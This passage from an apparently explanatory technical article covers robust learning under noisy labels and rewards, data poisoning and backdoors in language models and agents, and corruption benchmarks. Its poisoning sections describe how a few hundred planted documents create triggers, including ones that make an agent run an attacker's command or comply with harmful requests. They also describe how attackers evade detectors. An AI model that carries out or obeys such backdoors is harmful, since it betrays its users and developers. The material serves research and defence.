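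Noise in the test data, which no method could predict, accounts for about 10 units of the error for the curve and 2.5 for the surface. With β = 0.3, the error for the curve hardly changes even when 30 per cent of targets are wrong. For the surface, the Huber and absolute losses do no better than squared loss at that level because, as in linear regression, they do not limit the influence of a wrong input.

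A high breakdown point does not guarantee a small error, as the row for β = 0.1 shows. Under the theorem, β = 0.1 has the same breakdown point of 50 per cent as β = 0.3, yet its error on the curve is 25 times as large at 30 per cent contamination as on clean data. This is probably because the training settles on too large a value of s. If s were 1 instead of 0.1, a target that is 2 too high would keep 82 per cent of its weight, and the wrong targets would in turn keep s large.

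The network for the curve had 10,351 weights, 13 times the number of records, and did not memorise the errors at β = 0.3. This is encouraging, but most of the false targets lay far outside the normal noise and were easy to recognise. On real data about aircraft wings, concrete and Boston house prices, the best choice of β lowered the error by 16 to 22 per cent compared with least squares. The researchers left the worst-predicted fifth of the test records out of this comparison. Nobody knows which of those records are wrong, so a method that fits difficult but correct records poorly would also score well. They also chose β by the same score that they reported, which slightly favours their method.

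No choice of loss removes the basic limits on learning from contaminated data. Li and Neykov (2026) proved in *Minimaxity in Robust Nonparametric Regression* that, under strong contamination, the average squared error of any method is at least of the order of ε when the analyst knows only that the noise has bounded variance. If the noise and the possible functions have light tails, this lower bound drops to about ε². The square roots of these bounds match the two limits for estimating a mean, so fitting a flexible function does not avoid those limits.

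### Huber loss in deep networks

Networks trained with the Huber loss have a different kind of guarantee, against heavy-tailed noise. Ding, Li and Xue (2025), in *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks*, assume that the target equals f₀(x) plus noise with mean zero at every input. They call an estimator robust if the probability of a large error falls exponentially, as it does with normal noise. Earlier work had proved this for deep networks only if the Huber cut-off τ was fairly small and the noise had finite variance. The new theorem covers every large τ, even when the noise has infinite variance.

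Raising the cut-off τ reduces the bias term in the error bound but increases the term for chance. Apart from constants, logarithms and the error that even the best network of that size would make, the chance term is of order √(τ/ñ) and the bias term is of order v/τ^(m−1). Here ñ is the number of records adjusted for the size of the network, and v is a limit on the average m-th power of the noise. The bias arises because skewed noise can average zero when many small negative errors balance a few large positive ones, and the cut-off weakens only the large ones. With m = 2, v = 1 and ñ = 10,000, a cut-off of 10 gives 0.03 for chance and 0.1 for bias, while a cut-off of 100 gives 0.1 for chance and 0.01 for bias. The theorem does not cover a fixed share of wrong targets that all err in one direction, because the noise then does not average zero.

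These errors are averages over all inputs, so a network with a small average error can still be far off at some of them. Ding, Li and colleagues (*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks*, 2026) study the largest error at any input. They prove that for ReLU networks trained by least squares, this error shrinks no faster than n^(−1/(d+1)) in the worst case, where n is the number of training records and d is the number of input variables, even if the noise is bounded and the true function is very smooth. With ten variables, halving the error at that rate would take about 2,000 times as many records. Networks with smooth units can do much better if the true function is built from simpler functions of a few variables each, and with the Huber loss this holds even under heavy-tailed noise. For people who rely on individual predictions, such as a doctor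 choosing a treatment, the type of unit may matter as much as the loss.

### Can one loss handle wrong labels and changed inputs?

Jana and Ghosh (2026), in *rSDNet*, extend the approach to classification and make a bolder claim. They propose a family of losses that is meant to resist both wrong labels in training and adversarial perturbations, small changes to an input chosen to make a network err. In the simplest case the loss for an example with recorded label y is, up to a constant,

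Σ pⱼ^(1+β) − (1 + 1/β) p_y^β.

At β = 1, the loss is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the recorded class and 0 elsewhere. It stays bounded however low a probability the network assigns to the recorded class. Jana and Ghosh prove guarantees for symmetric label noise and for a very small amount of contamination in the inputs, and they report better resistance to both on three image datasets.

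The claim about labels follows from the same reasoning as for the other bounded losses, but the one about inputs is harder to accept as a general claim. A guarantee about contaminated training inputs applies to the fitting, and adversarial perturbations come later, when the weights are fixed. Even a loss that resisted contamination perfectly would only produce the network that clean data would have produced, and adversarial perturbations fool networks trained on clean data too.

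A bounded loss could still help indirectly if it keeps the network from memorising wrong labels. A network that memorises a mislabelled photograph gives the wrong answer in a small region around it, and a slight change to a similar photograph may be enough to reach that region. But a bounded loss can also make a network look safer than it is. Many attacks follow the slope of the loss to find a harmful change, and where the loss is nearly flat they may miss one that exists. Testing whether a bounded loss helps therefore requires attacks designed for these networks and a comparison with a network trained specifically against perturbations.

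### Testing with noise that people really make

Researchers most commonly test robustness to wrong labels by taking a dataset with good labels, changing a fixed share of the training labels at random, and measuring accuracy on unchanged test data. Repeating this at 0, 20, 40 and 60 per cent shows where a method begins to fail. Because the researchers know which labels are wrong, they can also count how many the network has memorised or the method has removed.

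Tests with random label errors overstate how well the methods handle human errors. Random errors usually look absurd, so they produce high losses, and they contradict each other, so correct labels easily outnumber any one wrong label. Human errors cluster on ambiguous examples and similar classes, where they agree with each other and resemble correct but difficult examples. Suppose 10 per cent of the labels in a set of photographs are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, the correct label is the majority everywhere. If they all fall on a recognisable sixth of the photographs, so that 60 per cent of that sixth carries the same wrong label, a network may learn the wrong answer for the whole sixth. Experimenters also often give the method the noise rate or tune it on clean validation data, but somebody with a real dataset may have neither.

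Datasets with real human errors avoid some of these problems. For CIFAR-10N, Jiaheng Wei and colleagues had three paid workers relabel each CIFAR-10 training photograph. A single worker's labels were wrong about 17 or 18 per cent of the time, and the majority label about 9 per cent. When the researchers chose a wrong label wherever any of the three workers had given one, the rate rose to 40 per cent. Researchers can compare these human errors with random errors at the same rate on the same photographs. A method that does well only with random errors probably relies on the errors being random.

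The test labels need checking too. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that at least 3.3 per cent of labels are wrong on average across ten popular test sets, and at least 6 per cent in the ImageNet validation set. A trained model flagged suspicious labels, and people then checked them and found that about half were wrong. On the corrected labels, smaller networks sometimes outperformed larger ones that had scored better on the original labels.

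Such a reversal can happen when a network learns the annotators' habits. For example, a test set might have 5 per cent wrong labels. Network A is right about 98 per cent of the photographs, including all the mislabelled ones, so it scores 93 per cent. Network B repeats the annotators' mistake on 3 per cent of the photographs and misclassifies another 1 per cent that are correctly labelled. It is right about only 96 per cent but scores 97, because the repeated mistakes match the labels and count as correct. Random errors in the test labels would lower both scores but would usually leave A ahead. An audit should therefore include a random sample of labels as well as the suspicious ones, since a model that shares the annotators' habits will not flag their common mistakes.

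### Wrong preferences and rewards

Companies that train language models often use a different type of label, in which a person compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that theLaTeX-free expression 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)) estimates the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b, where Δ is a's score minus b's. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores.

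If each choice between two answers is reversed at random with probability η, a true preference of 90 per cent appears as η + (1 − 2η) × 0.9. For η = 0.2 that is 74 per cent, and the fitted difference in scores drops from 2.2 to 1.0. The answers keep their order, but the differences between their scores shrink, much as classical measurement error flattens a regression slope. Errors that share a direction are worse. If people tend to pick the longer answer regardless of its quality, the reward model learns to reward length, and more choices of the same kind make it more confident without correcting the error.

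It is hard to measure how many preference labels are wrong. OpenAI reported in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT that its trained labellers agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. If every pair of responses had one right answer and labellers erred independently, each would be wrong about 16 per cent of the time. Some of the disagreement surely reflects differences in taste, and in those cases there may be no true label.

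Loss correction works here too. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply it to direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. If L(a, b) is the loss for a recorded preference for a over b, they use

((1 − η) L(a, b) − η L(b, a))/(1 − 2η)

instead. Averaged over random reversals, this equals the loss on the true preferences. The two coefficients are 1.33 and −0.33 for η = 0.2 but 3 and −2 for η = 0.4, so the corrected loss becomes much more variable as the noise increases.

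For mathematics and programming, a computer can often check a model's answer and give a reward of 1 or 0. Random errors in these rewards seem to do surprisingly little damage. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed 40 per cent of the rewards at random while training Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematical problems. The model's accuracy rose from 5 to 72 per cent, compared with 75 per cent when the rewards were correct. This is plausible because right answers still receive a higher average reward than wrong ones, although the difference shrinks to a fifth of its original size, and training averages over many attempts.

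Another result casts doubt on what such experiments measure. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to the answers. Its score on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or nothing. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) presents evidence that the Qwen models had probably seen many of these problems before, which would explain the gains. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards brought steady improvement. A test of noisy rewards therefore needs new problems, several families of models, and a comparison with purely random rewards.

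Systematic errors are more dangerous in a reward than in an ordinary label, because the model being trained produces the answers that receive the rewards. Suppose a checking program wrongly accepts every answer that ends in a particular phrase. In a fixed dataset, such answers might be one in ten thousand and do no harm. During training, however, the model is rewarded whenever it happens to use the phrase, so it uses it more often, until most of its answers contain it. Because an error rate that was low before training can rise in this way, people need to check samples of highly rewarded answers during training.

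## Records planted in the training set

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training records to change what a model learns. An attacker can make every planted record push the model in the same direction, whereas careless labellers make mistakes that partly contradict each other.

Some attackers want to lower a network's overall accuracy, for example by reversing many labels. Others want the network to make one particular mistake, such as letting a certain sender's mail through a spam filter. Others plant a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a trigger such as a pattern in a picture, a word or a style of writing. The network behaves normally unless the trigger appears in its input.

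### A weaker attacker with a different aim

In the strong contamination model, the adversary sees the whole clean sample and can replace any records, up to a fraction ε of them. Someone who plants text on the public web can usually add pages but not delete other people's, and doesn't know which pages a developer will keep. Such an attack is closer to additive contamination by an oblivious adversary, although a dishonest contractor with access to the dataset could do more.

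A guarantee against strong contamination therefore covers these weaker attackers, but it usually limits only the average error on clean data. A network that errs on at most 1 per cent of clean inputs could still be wrong every time a certain phrase appears, if fewer than 1 per cent of clean inputs contain that phrase. If the trigger never occurs in clean data, the backdoor adds nothing to the average error.

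### General damage grows with the share

For an attacker who only wants to do general damage, the share of planted records does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with a controlled share ε of corrupted text and compared them with matching models trained on clean text. They measured perplexity on clean text, which is the exponential of the average loss per token (a token is a word or part of a word). A perplexity of 50 means that the text is as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The relative increase in perplexity was approximately

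C εᵃ,

where the exponent a was not a whole number and changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

The fractional exponent is surprising because smooth models give a = 2. If a share ε of records equals 20 and the clean mean is 0, the sample mean moves by 20ε, which raises the average squared loss on clean data by 400ε². Halving the share from 5 to 2.5 per cent cuts this increase from 1 to 0.25. Halder and colleagues prove that the increase scales with ε² whenever the loss is smooth around a well-defined minimum. The weights then move in proportion to ε, and the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises only with the square of that movement.

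Their explanation for other exponents combines heavy-tailed data with a cut-off τ that limits the influence of extreme records. A higher cut-off reduces the bias from clipping clean data, which is of order τ^(−β), but increases the effect of the poison, which is of order ετ^γ. Balancing the two gives a loss of order

ε^(2β/(β+γ)).

With β = γ = 1, the estimate has an error of order √ε, as the trimmed mean does under bounded variance, and the loss grows in proportion to ε. Small amounts of poisoned data then do much more harm than the smooth theory predicts. Halder and colleagues hypothesize that stopping a network's training after a limited time acts as such a cut-off.

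### A near-constant number of documents

Backdoors seem to follow a different rule. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents in the data for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token of a huge collection of text. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through each dataset and trained three models for every combination, 72 in all.

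The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 planted documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough.

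| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 planted documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The share falls by a factor of more than 20 from the first row to the last, but the backdoor was about equally strong in all four rows.

In experiments that used less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the planted share from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success again depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen. The model needed more planted examples when each batch contained many of them, perhaps because the number of separate weight updates matters.

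The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that usually follows pretraining. The language-switching backdoor worked in GPT-3.5 Turbo more than 80 per cent of the time after 50 to 90 planted examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. By the formula the researchers fitted, a dataset a hundred times larger requires only about five more planted examples. They also taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and the number of planted examples again mattered far more than their share of the dataset.

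The pretraining result covers only simple behaviour, though. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that it does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model something as complex as leaking data, and that leading models are much larger than those in the study.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic later training. In small trials, they fine-tuned the language-switching models on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the same treatment almost removed it from Pythia. But these examples targeted the planted behaviour, which a developer would not normally know about.

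### Why a count strains a theory of shares

If the number of planted records stays fixed while the dataset grows, ε tends to zero, and so do the bounds on the error that contamination can cause in estimating a mean. For data with bounded variance, the fall in ε between the first and last rows of the table would reduce the largest possible error to about a fifth, but the backdoor did not weaken.

The theory still holds here, but ε should be measured among the records that contain the trigger rather than across the whole training set, because a backdoor affects only inputs that contain the trigger. If 250 training documents contain it and all of them are planted, the contamination fraction among those records is 100 per cent, above the limit of one half. Nothing in the data shows that the trigger phrase should not lead to gibberish, so a model that learns this has fitted its data correctly.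 A rule against learning from a few hundred unusual documents would prevent the backdoor, but it would also prevent the model from learning about a rare disease.

This explanation suggests that a trigger that also occurs in clean text should be less effective in a larger dataset. Suppose a phrase appears in one clean document in a million. In a dataset of 10 million documents, the 250 planted documents outnumber the clean ones containing the phrase by 25 to 1. In a dataset of a billion, they make up only a fifth of the documents containing it. Experiments with very rare triggers cannot test this prediction.

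The explanation also does not show why the number should be 250 rather than 25, which depends on how the network trains. When Souly and colleagues multiplied the learning rate (which sets the size of each weight update) by 16 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of examples needed for 80 per cent success fell from 90 to 20.

### More harmful behaviour and later training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the 2025 study, tested a more dangerous backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. It was meant to make an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's machine. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1 per cent were planted. They then trained the models, in three stages and only on clean data, to act as agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer.

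The table shows how often the finished agents did this with the more effective of two kinds of planted document. One trigger could occur naturally in a user's request, and the other was a rare string that an attacker would have to put in the agent's input.

| Weights | Natural trigger: one attempt | At least once in 32 attempts | Rare trigger: one attempt | At least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
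| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

These figures are averages over three training runs, which sometimes differed widely. The 51.9 per cent for the middle model with the natural trigger averages results ranging from 24 to 84 per cent. Still, the figures show that later training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor, and that larger models may retain it better.

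A share of 0.1 per cent is about 500,000 documents here, so this attack needed far more than 250. When Hu and colleagues planted only 250, the agents never ran the command in any of five runs. The comparison with the earlier study is not quite fair, because these documents had about 200 tokens each and the earlier ones about 1,700. In single runs with 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, success over 32 attempts was 0.6 per cent for the smallest model, 20.8 per cent for the middle one and 0.8 per cent for the largest. These results vary too much to show whether a constant number of documents would be enough for this behaviour.

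Planted opinions seem to fade more easily. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text that favoured one company over a competitor. With 0.1 per cent of the tokens planted, models of every size from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights preferred the favoured company about 20 percentage points more often than clean models did. After ordinary instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, the difference fell to 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. Larger models lost more of the effect, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. The two studies differ in the planted behaviour, the later training and the measure of success, and it's unclear which difference explains the opposite results.

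Graf and colleagues' results before instruction tuning also suggest that the number of planted tokens matters more than their share of the training data. About 260,000 planted tokens shifted the smallest model by 9.5 points, and about 520,000 shifted the largest by 11.2, although their share of the training data was only a tenth of that for the smallest model. This fits poorly with the explanation based on relevant records, because the larger dataset presumably also contained more clean text about the same companies. However, the planted text had a narrow question-and-answer form that clean text may rarely use.

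### When clean data strengthen the poison

Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on 5,000 planted examples that all contained the same name. The examples were lists of numbers generated by a copy of the model that had been told to answer in German, so none contained a German word. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 similar lists generated without the name or the German instruction, the model answered in German on 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned the name and on none of the others.

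The effect also occurs with a more common kind of poison. In one experiment, a small network that reads handwritten digits was trained on 500 images of digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label "7". The network then misread other digits with a patch as 7 in 9.8 per cent of cases. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set raised this to 60.5 per cent.

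Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. In a simplified version, the task is a feature with the value 3, the trigger is a feature with the value 1, and the planted behaviour is an output of 1. If every example is planted, the coefficients a and b must satisfy

3a + b = 1.

With a very small penalty, the regression fits the solution with the smallest a² + b², which is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The task accounts for most of the behaviour, and the trigger alone produces an output of only 0.1. Clean examples of the same task without the trigger add the condition 3a = 0, which makes a = 0 and b = 1, so the trigger alone produces the full behaviour.

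Contamination theory allows for a particular set of planted records that can do more harm at a small share of the data than at a large one, even though the worst an adversary can do never gets easier to prevent as ε grows. When Clarke and colleagues kept the dataset at 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7 per cent with 30 per cent of the data planted. The rate was zero when all of the data was clean and when all of it was planted. The number of planted examples also matters, since they found that the backdoor needs some minimum number to work.

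### Looking for planted records

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, divides defences by whether they act before, during or after training. Filters that developers already use for other reasons remove some of the poison. Graf and colleagues estimated that outsiders could get text into a typical training set through about 0.13 per cent of web pages. The share is small mostly because few pages accept text from outsiders and quality filters reject many of those that do. They suggest filtering outsiders' text separately and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find additions. Rewriting the training text with another model removed planted nonsense but left about two-thirds of the planted claims.

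The spectral signatures method, which Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry introduced in 2018, applies the idea of the filter algorithm to a network's internal representations. The engineer first trains a network on all the data, including any planted records. A late layer turns each example into a list of numbers, called its embedding. For each class, the engineer computes the direction in which the embeddings vary most and scores every example by its distance from the class average along that direction. The engineer then discards the examples with the highest scores and trains the network again.

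The method works if the network represents the trigger distinctly, which it often does because something inside the network has to signal when to give the planted answer. Suppose 250 of the 5,000 photographs labelled "stop" are planted. If the clean embeddings have variance 1 in every direction and the planted ones lie 10 units away in a common direction, the variance in that direction is 5.7, as in the earlier filter example.

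Real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others. If the photographs differ most between day and night, with a variance of 16 along that direction, the method uses that direction and may discard clean photographs taken at night. SPECTRE, a refinement by Jonathan Hayase and colleagues (2021), first estimates the covariance matrix of the clean embeddings robustly. It then rescales the embeddings so that clean examples have a variance of about 1 in every direction, including the one between day and night. The planted direction still has a variance of 5.7, so it now stands out.

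The estimate has to be robust because the ordinary covariance matrix includes the planted records. Rescaling by it would divide 5.7 by 5.7 and hide them. But a robust estimate needs a number of examples that grows with the square of the number of variables. For 512-number embeddings, that is about 260,000 examples, ignoring constants, and the class has only 5,000. Reducing the embeddings to their 50 most variable directions lowers the requirement to 2,500, but may discard the direction that contains the poison.

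The defence could still fail even if it estimated the covariance perfectly. When the filter is used to estimate a mean, corrupted records that barely raise the variance can barely move the mean, so missing them does little harm. The harm from a backdoor is not limited in this way. Planted embeddings only 2 units from the clean ones raise the variance to just 1.14, but the network's last layer may still separate them well enough to produce a different output.

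The embeddings also come from a network trained on the planted records. Bahng and Zhang explain that if these records distort the embeddings, clean and planted examples may no longer be geometrically separable, and the filter's guarantees then no longer hold. They describe defence against such attacks as an open problem. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that attackers can design poison that works while leaving little separation between clean and planted examples in the embeddings.

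Planted records are even harder to detect in pretraining data. If they make up 0.00016 per cent of the data and lie 10 units away, they add only about 0.00016 to the variance, which nobody could distinguish from chance. An engineer can search labelled photographs one class at a time, which raises the planted share within the class under attack, but ordinary text is not divided into classes.

### Certificates from voting

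An engineer can limit how many networks each planted record affects without having to find the records. Deep partition aggregation, which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published in 2021, divides the training data into separate parts, trains one network on each part and has the networks vote on each new input. Each planted record lies in only one part, so it can change only one vote. The median of means limits the effect of bad records in the same way, since each record can change the mean of only one group.

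Suppose 11 networks look at a photograph of a road sign. Eight vote "stop", two vote "give way" and one votes "speed limit". An attacker who changes one vote from "stop" to "give way" reduces the lead from 6 to 4, and a second changed vote reduces it to 2. A third produces a tie. If ties go against "stop", two planted records cannot change the answer and three might. In general the certificate covers

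⌊(a − b − t)/2⌋

added or removed records, where a and b are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and t is 1 if the runner-up wins ties and 0 otherwise. Replacing a record counts as removing one and adding another.

The proof requires each record to be assigned to a part based only on its own content. If the engineer dealt out the records in order, one extra record could shift all the later ones into different parts and affect every network. Training on the same data must also always produce the same network.

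The certificate also holds for inputs that contain a trigger. If the dataset contains no more planted records than the certificate allows, the vote on such an input is the same as it would have been with clean data. The vote can still be wrong, because the certificate guarantees only that the planted records did not change it.

The limit is a count of records, so it suits backdoors better than a limit on ε does, but guaranteeing resistance to many records requires splitting the data among many networks. To guarantee resistance to 250 planted documents, at least 501 networks must all agree (or 500 if ties are broken in favor of the original prediction). Dividing 260 billion tokens among 501 networks leaves about 520 million for each, enough for a model with only 26 million weights by the rule of 20 tokens per weight. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more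 than 500 added records for handwritten digits, but against only nine for the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

### Testing resistance to poison

To test a network's resistance, researchers plant their own records in the training set and train the network from scratch. They then measure the attack success rate, which is how often the trigger produces the planted behaviour, and clean accuracy, which is how well the network performs without the trigger. Clean accuracy alone is little help in detecting poisoning. In the agent study, the largest models scored 58.5 per cent on standard tests after poisoned pretraining and 58.3 per cent after clean pretraining.

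Souly and colleagues also tried phrases similar to the trigger, to see whether the backdoor was specific to it. Hu and colleagues gave the triggered prompts to models trained without any poison, and those models never produced the attacker's command. Without such a baseline, a researcher might mistake an ordinary error for an effect of the poison.

The measured danger also depends on when the model is tested. Immediately after pretraining, the largest model of Hu and colleagues produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 30 per cent of prompts with the natural trigger. After the first stage of later training on clean data, the figure rose to 92 per cent, probably because the model had by then learned the conversation format. Testing only the pretrained model would have greatly underestimated the danger of the planted command, though it would have overestimated the danger of planted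 opinions.

It is best to vary the number of planted records and the amount of clean data separately. Clarke and colleagues' results show that a suspicious set of records can look harmless when tested on its own. Each combination also needs several runs because training runs with the same settings differ so much.

Researchers testing a defence that removes records need to count both the planted records it misses and the sound ones it discards. A detector that flags 0.1 per cent of sound documents would flag 200,000 in a dataset of 200 million, alongside at most 250 planted ones. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, removing 60 per cent of the 250 planted documents would have left 100, too few for the backdoor to work. But an attacker who expected the filter could plant more documents or write them to pass it.

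Tests therefore have to include attackers who know the defence and design their records to evade it. Success against older attacks is weak evidence, because their designers had no reason to avoid a detector that did not yet exist. A voting certificate covers informed attackers within its limit, so researchers mainly need to check that the implementation meets the proof's conditions and measure how much accuracy the network loses by training on small parts of the data.

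## Inputs degraded by noise, blur, weather and typing errors

Planted records and wrong labels do harm during training, whereas fog, a bad telephone line or a misspelt question affects a network after its weights have stopped changing. Researchers call these ordinary degradations common corruptions, to distinguish them from changes designed to make a particular network fail.

Training methods that resist bad training records don't protect a network against degraded inputs, because even a network trained on clean data can fail in fog. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, learned from mostly sound photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, found that it misclassified 24 per cent of clean test photographs, and their figures imply an error rate of about 71 per cent on photographs with added Gaussian noise.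 A filter for bad training records would have found little to remove, so it could hardly have lowered the error rate on noisy photographs.

They define corruption robustness as the average accuracy

E₍c∼C₎ P₍(x,y)∼D₎[f(c(x)) = y],

where f is the network, D is the clean distribution and c is a corruption drawn from a set C. The correct answer y is still the one for the clean photograph.

### ImageNet-C

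ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich made the test set ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot (from the graininess of light), impulse (from bit errors) |
| Blur | out of focus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog |
| Digital | brightness, contrast, local stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

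Each corruption has five severities, which makes 75 versions of the test set. Where possible, the corruption also varies between photographs, so each one has a different fog pattern, for example.

Networks are not supposed to be trained on these 15 corruptions. People cope well with unfamiliar distortions, such as a new photo filter, and the benchmark is meant to measure the same ability in networks. Earlier experiments had found that training on one type of blur does not prepare a network for other types, so a network trained on the test corruptions could score well and still fail on new ones. Researchers may train on other distortions, and they can tune their methods on four additional corruptions, including speckle noise and spatter.

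### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an image network from 2012. If E(s, c) is the error rate on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c),

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over all the corruptions. The table gives invented error rates, in per cent, for a benchmark with only two.

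| | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, new network | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| Noise, AlexNet | 64 | 72 | 80 | 88 | 96 | 80 |
| Brightness, new network | 20 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 30 | 25 |
| Brightness, AlexNet | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 50 |

The corruption error is 250/400 = 62.5 per cent for noise and 125/250 = 50 per cent for brightness, so the mCE is 56 per cent. The network's average error rate is 37.5 per cent, so an mCE above 50 per cent does not mean that it is wrong more than half the time. The baseline also determines how much each corruption counts. Lowering the average error on either corruption by 8 points reduces the corruption error by 10 points for noise but by 16 for brightness, because AlexNet made fewer errors on brightness.

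A network can have a low mCE simply because it is accurate on clean photographs. The relative mCE therefore subtracts each network's clean error rate from its error rates on corrupted images before dividing. If the clean error rates are 20 per cent for the new network and 40 per cent for AlexNet, the ratios are (50 − 20)/(80 − 40) = 75 per cent for noise and (25 − 20)/(50 − 40) = 50 per cent for brightness, and the relative mCE is their average, 62.5 per cent.

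### From AlexNet to current models

| Network (2019 results) | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, the mCE fell by almost a quarter, but the relative mCE rose slightly. AlexNet's error rate averaged about 79 per cent over all 75 versions and ResNet-50's about 61, so corruption raised each network's error rate by 35 to 37 points. ResNet-50 did better on corrupted photographs mainly because it did better on all photographs. Corruption raised error rates less for the later designs in the last two rows.

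Large vision models have since surpassed much of this earlier work. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a model with 7 billion weights that learned from images without labels. With those weights fixed and only a simple classifier trained on top, the model scored 19.6 on ImageNet-C (lower is better). That is less than a third of ResNet-50's figure, whether measured as mCE or as plain error rate. SigLIP 2, another large model, was slightly more accurate on clean photographs (89.1 against 88.4 per cent) but scored 30.0 on ImageNet-C. Web-DINO has as many weights as DINOv3 and scored 31.2, so size alone does not explain the result.

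These scores no longer quite measure how well models handle corruptions they did not see in training, which is what the benchmark was designed to test. Very large training sets probably contain many blurred, foggy and heavily compressed pictures, and a rule against training on them is almost impossible to enforce.

Models that answer questions about pictures have different weaknesses. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 open models of this kind with 49 types of alteration. On MMBench, a set of questions that mostly require looking at the picture, strong darkening lowered the scores of the nine models in the main comparison by an average of 1.6 points. The mildest frosted-glass blur, which hardly spoils a picture for people, lowered them by 8.1. The largest drop, 34 points, came from a resizing operation. The researchers suspect that this pattern arises because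 the models cut a picture into small patches, and displaced pixels change the contents of a patch more than darkening does, but they did not test this explanation.

Some of the losses may arise simply because altering a picture can change the right answer. Mirroring the pictures lowered scores by 6.9 points, and inverting the colours lowered them by 10.1. Mirroring changes the answer to a question about which object is on the left, and inversion changes the answer to one about colour. A model that described the altered picture correctly would lose points on such questions.

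### Benchmarks with new corruptions

ImageNet-C applies much the same fog or blur over the whole picture, while real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, use the distance d(x) from the camera to whatever appears at pixel x. Their fog follows the standard optical formula

I(x) = R(x)t(x) + A(1 − t(x)), with t(x) = e^(−βd(x)),

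where R is the clear picture, A the brightness of the fog, and β its density. Suppose that two dark objects have brightness 0.2, the fog has brightness 0.9, and β is 0.02 per metre. An object 10 metres away then appears with brightness 0.33 and can still stand out, while one 100 metres away appears with brightness 0.81 and almost disappears. In the same way, their motion blur smears near objects more than distant ones, and their focus blur leaves objects at one distance sharp.

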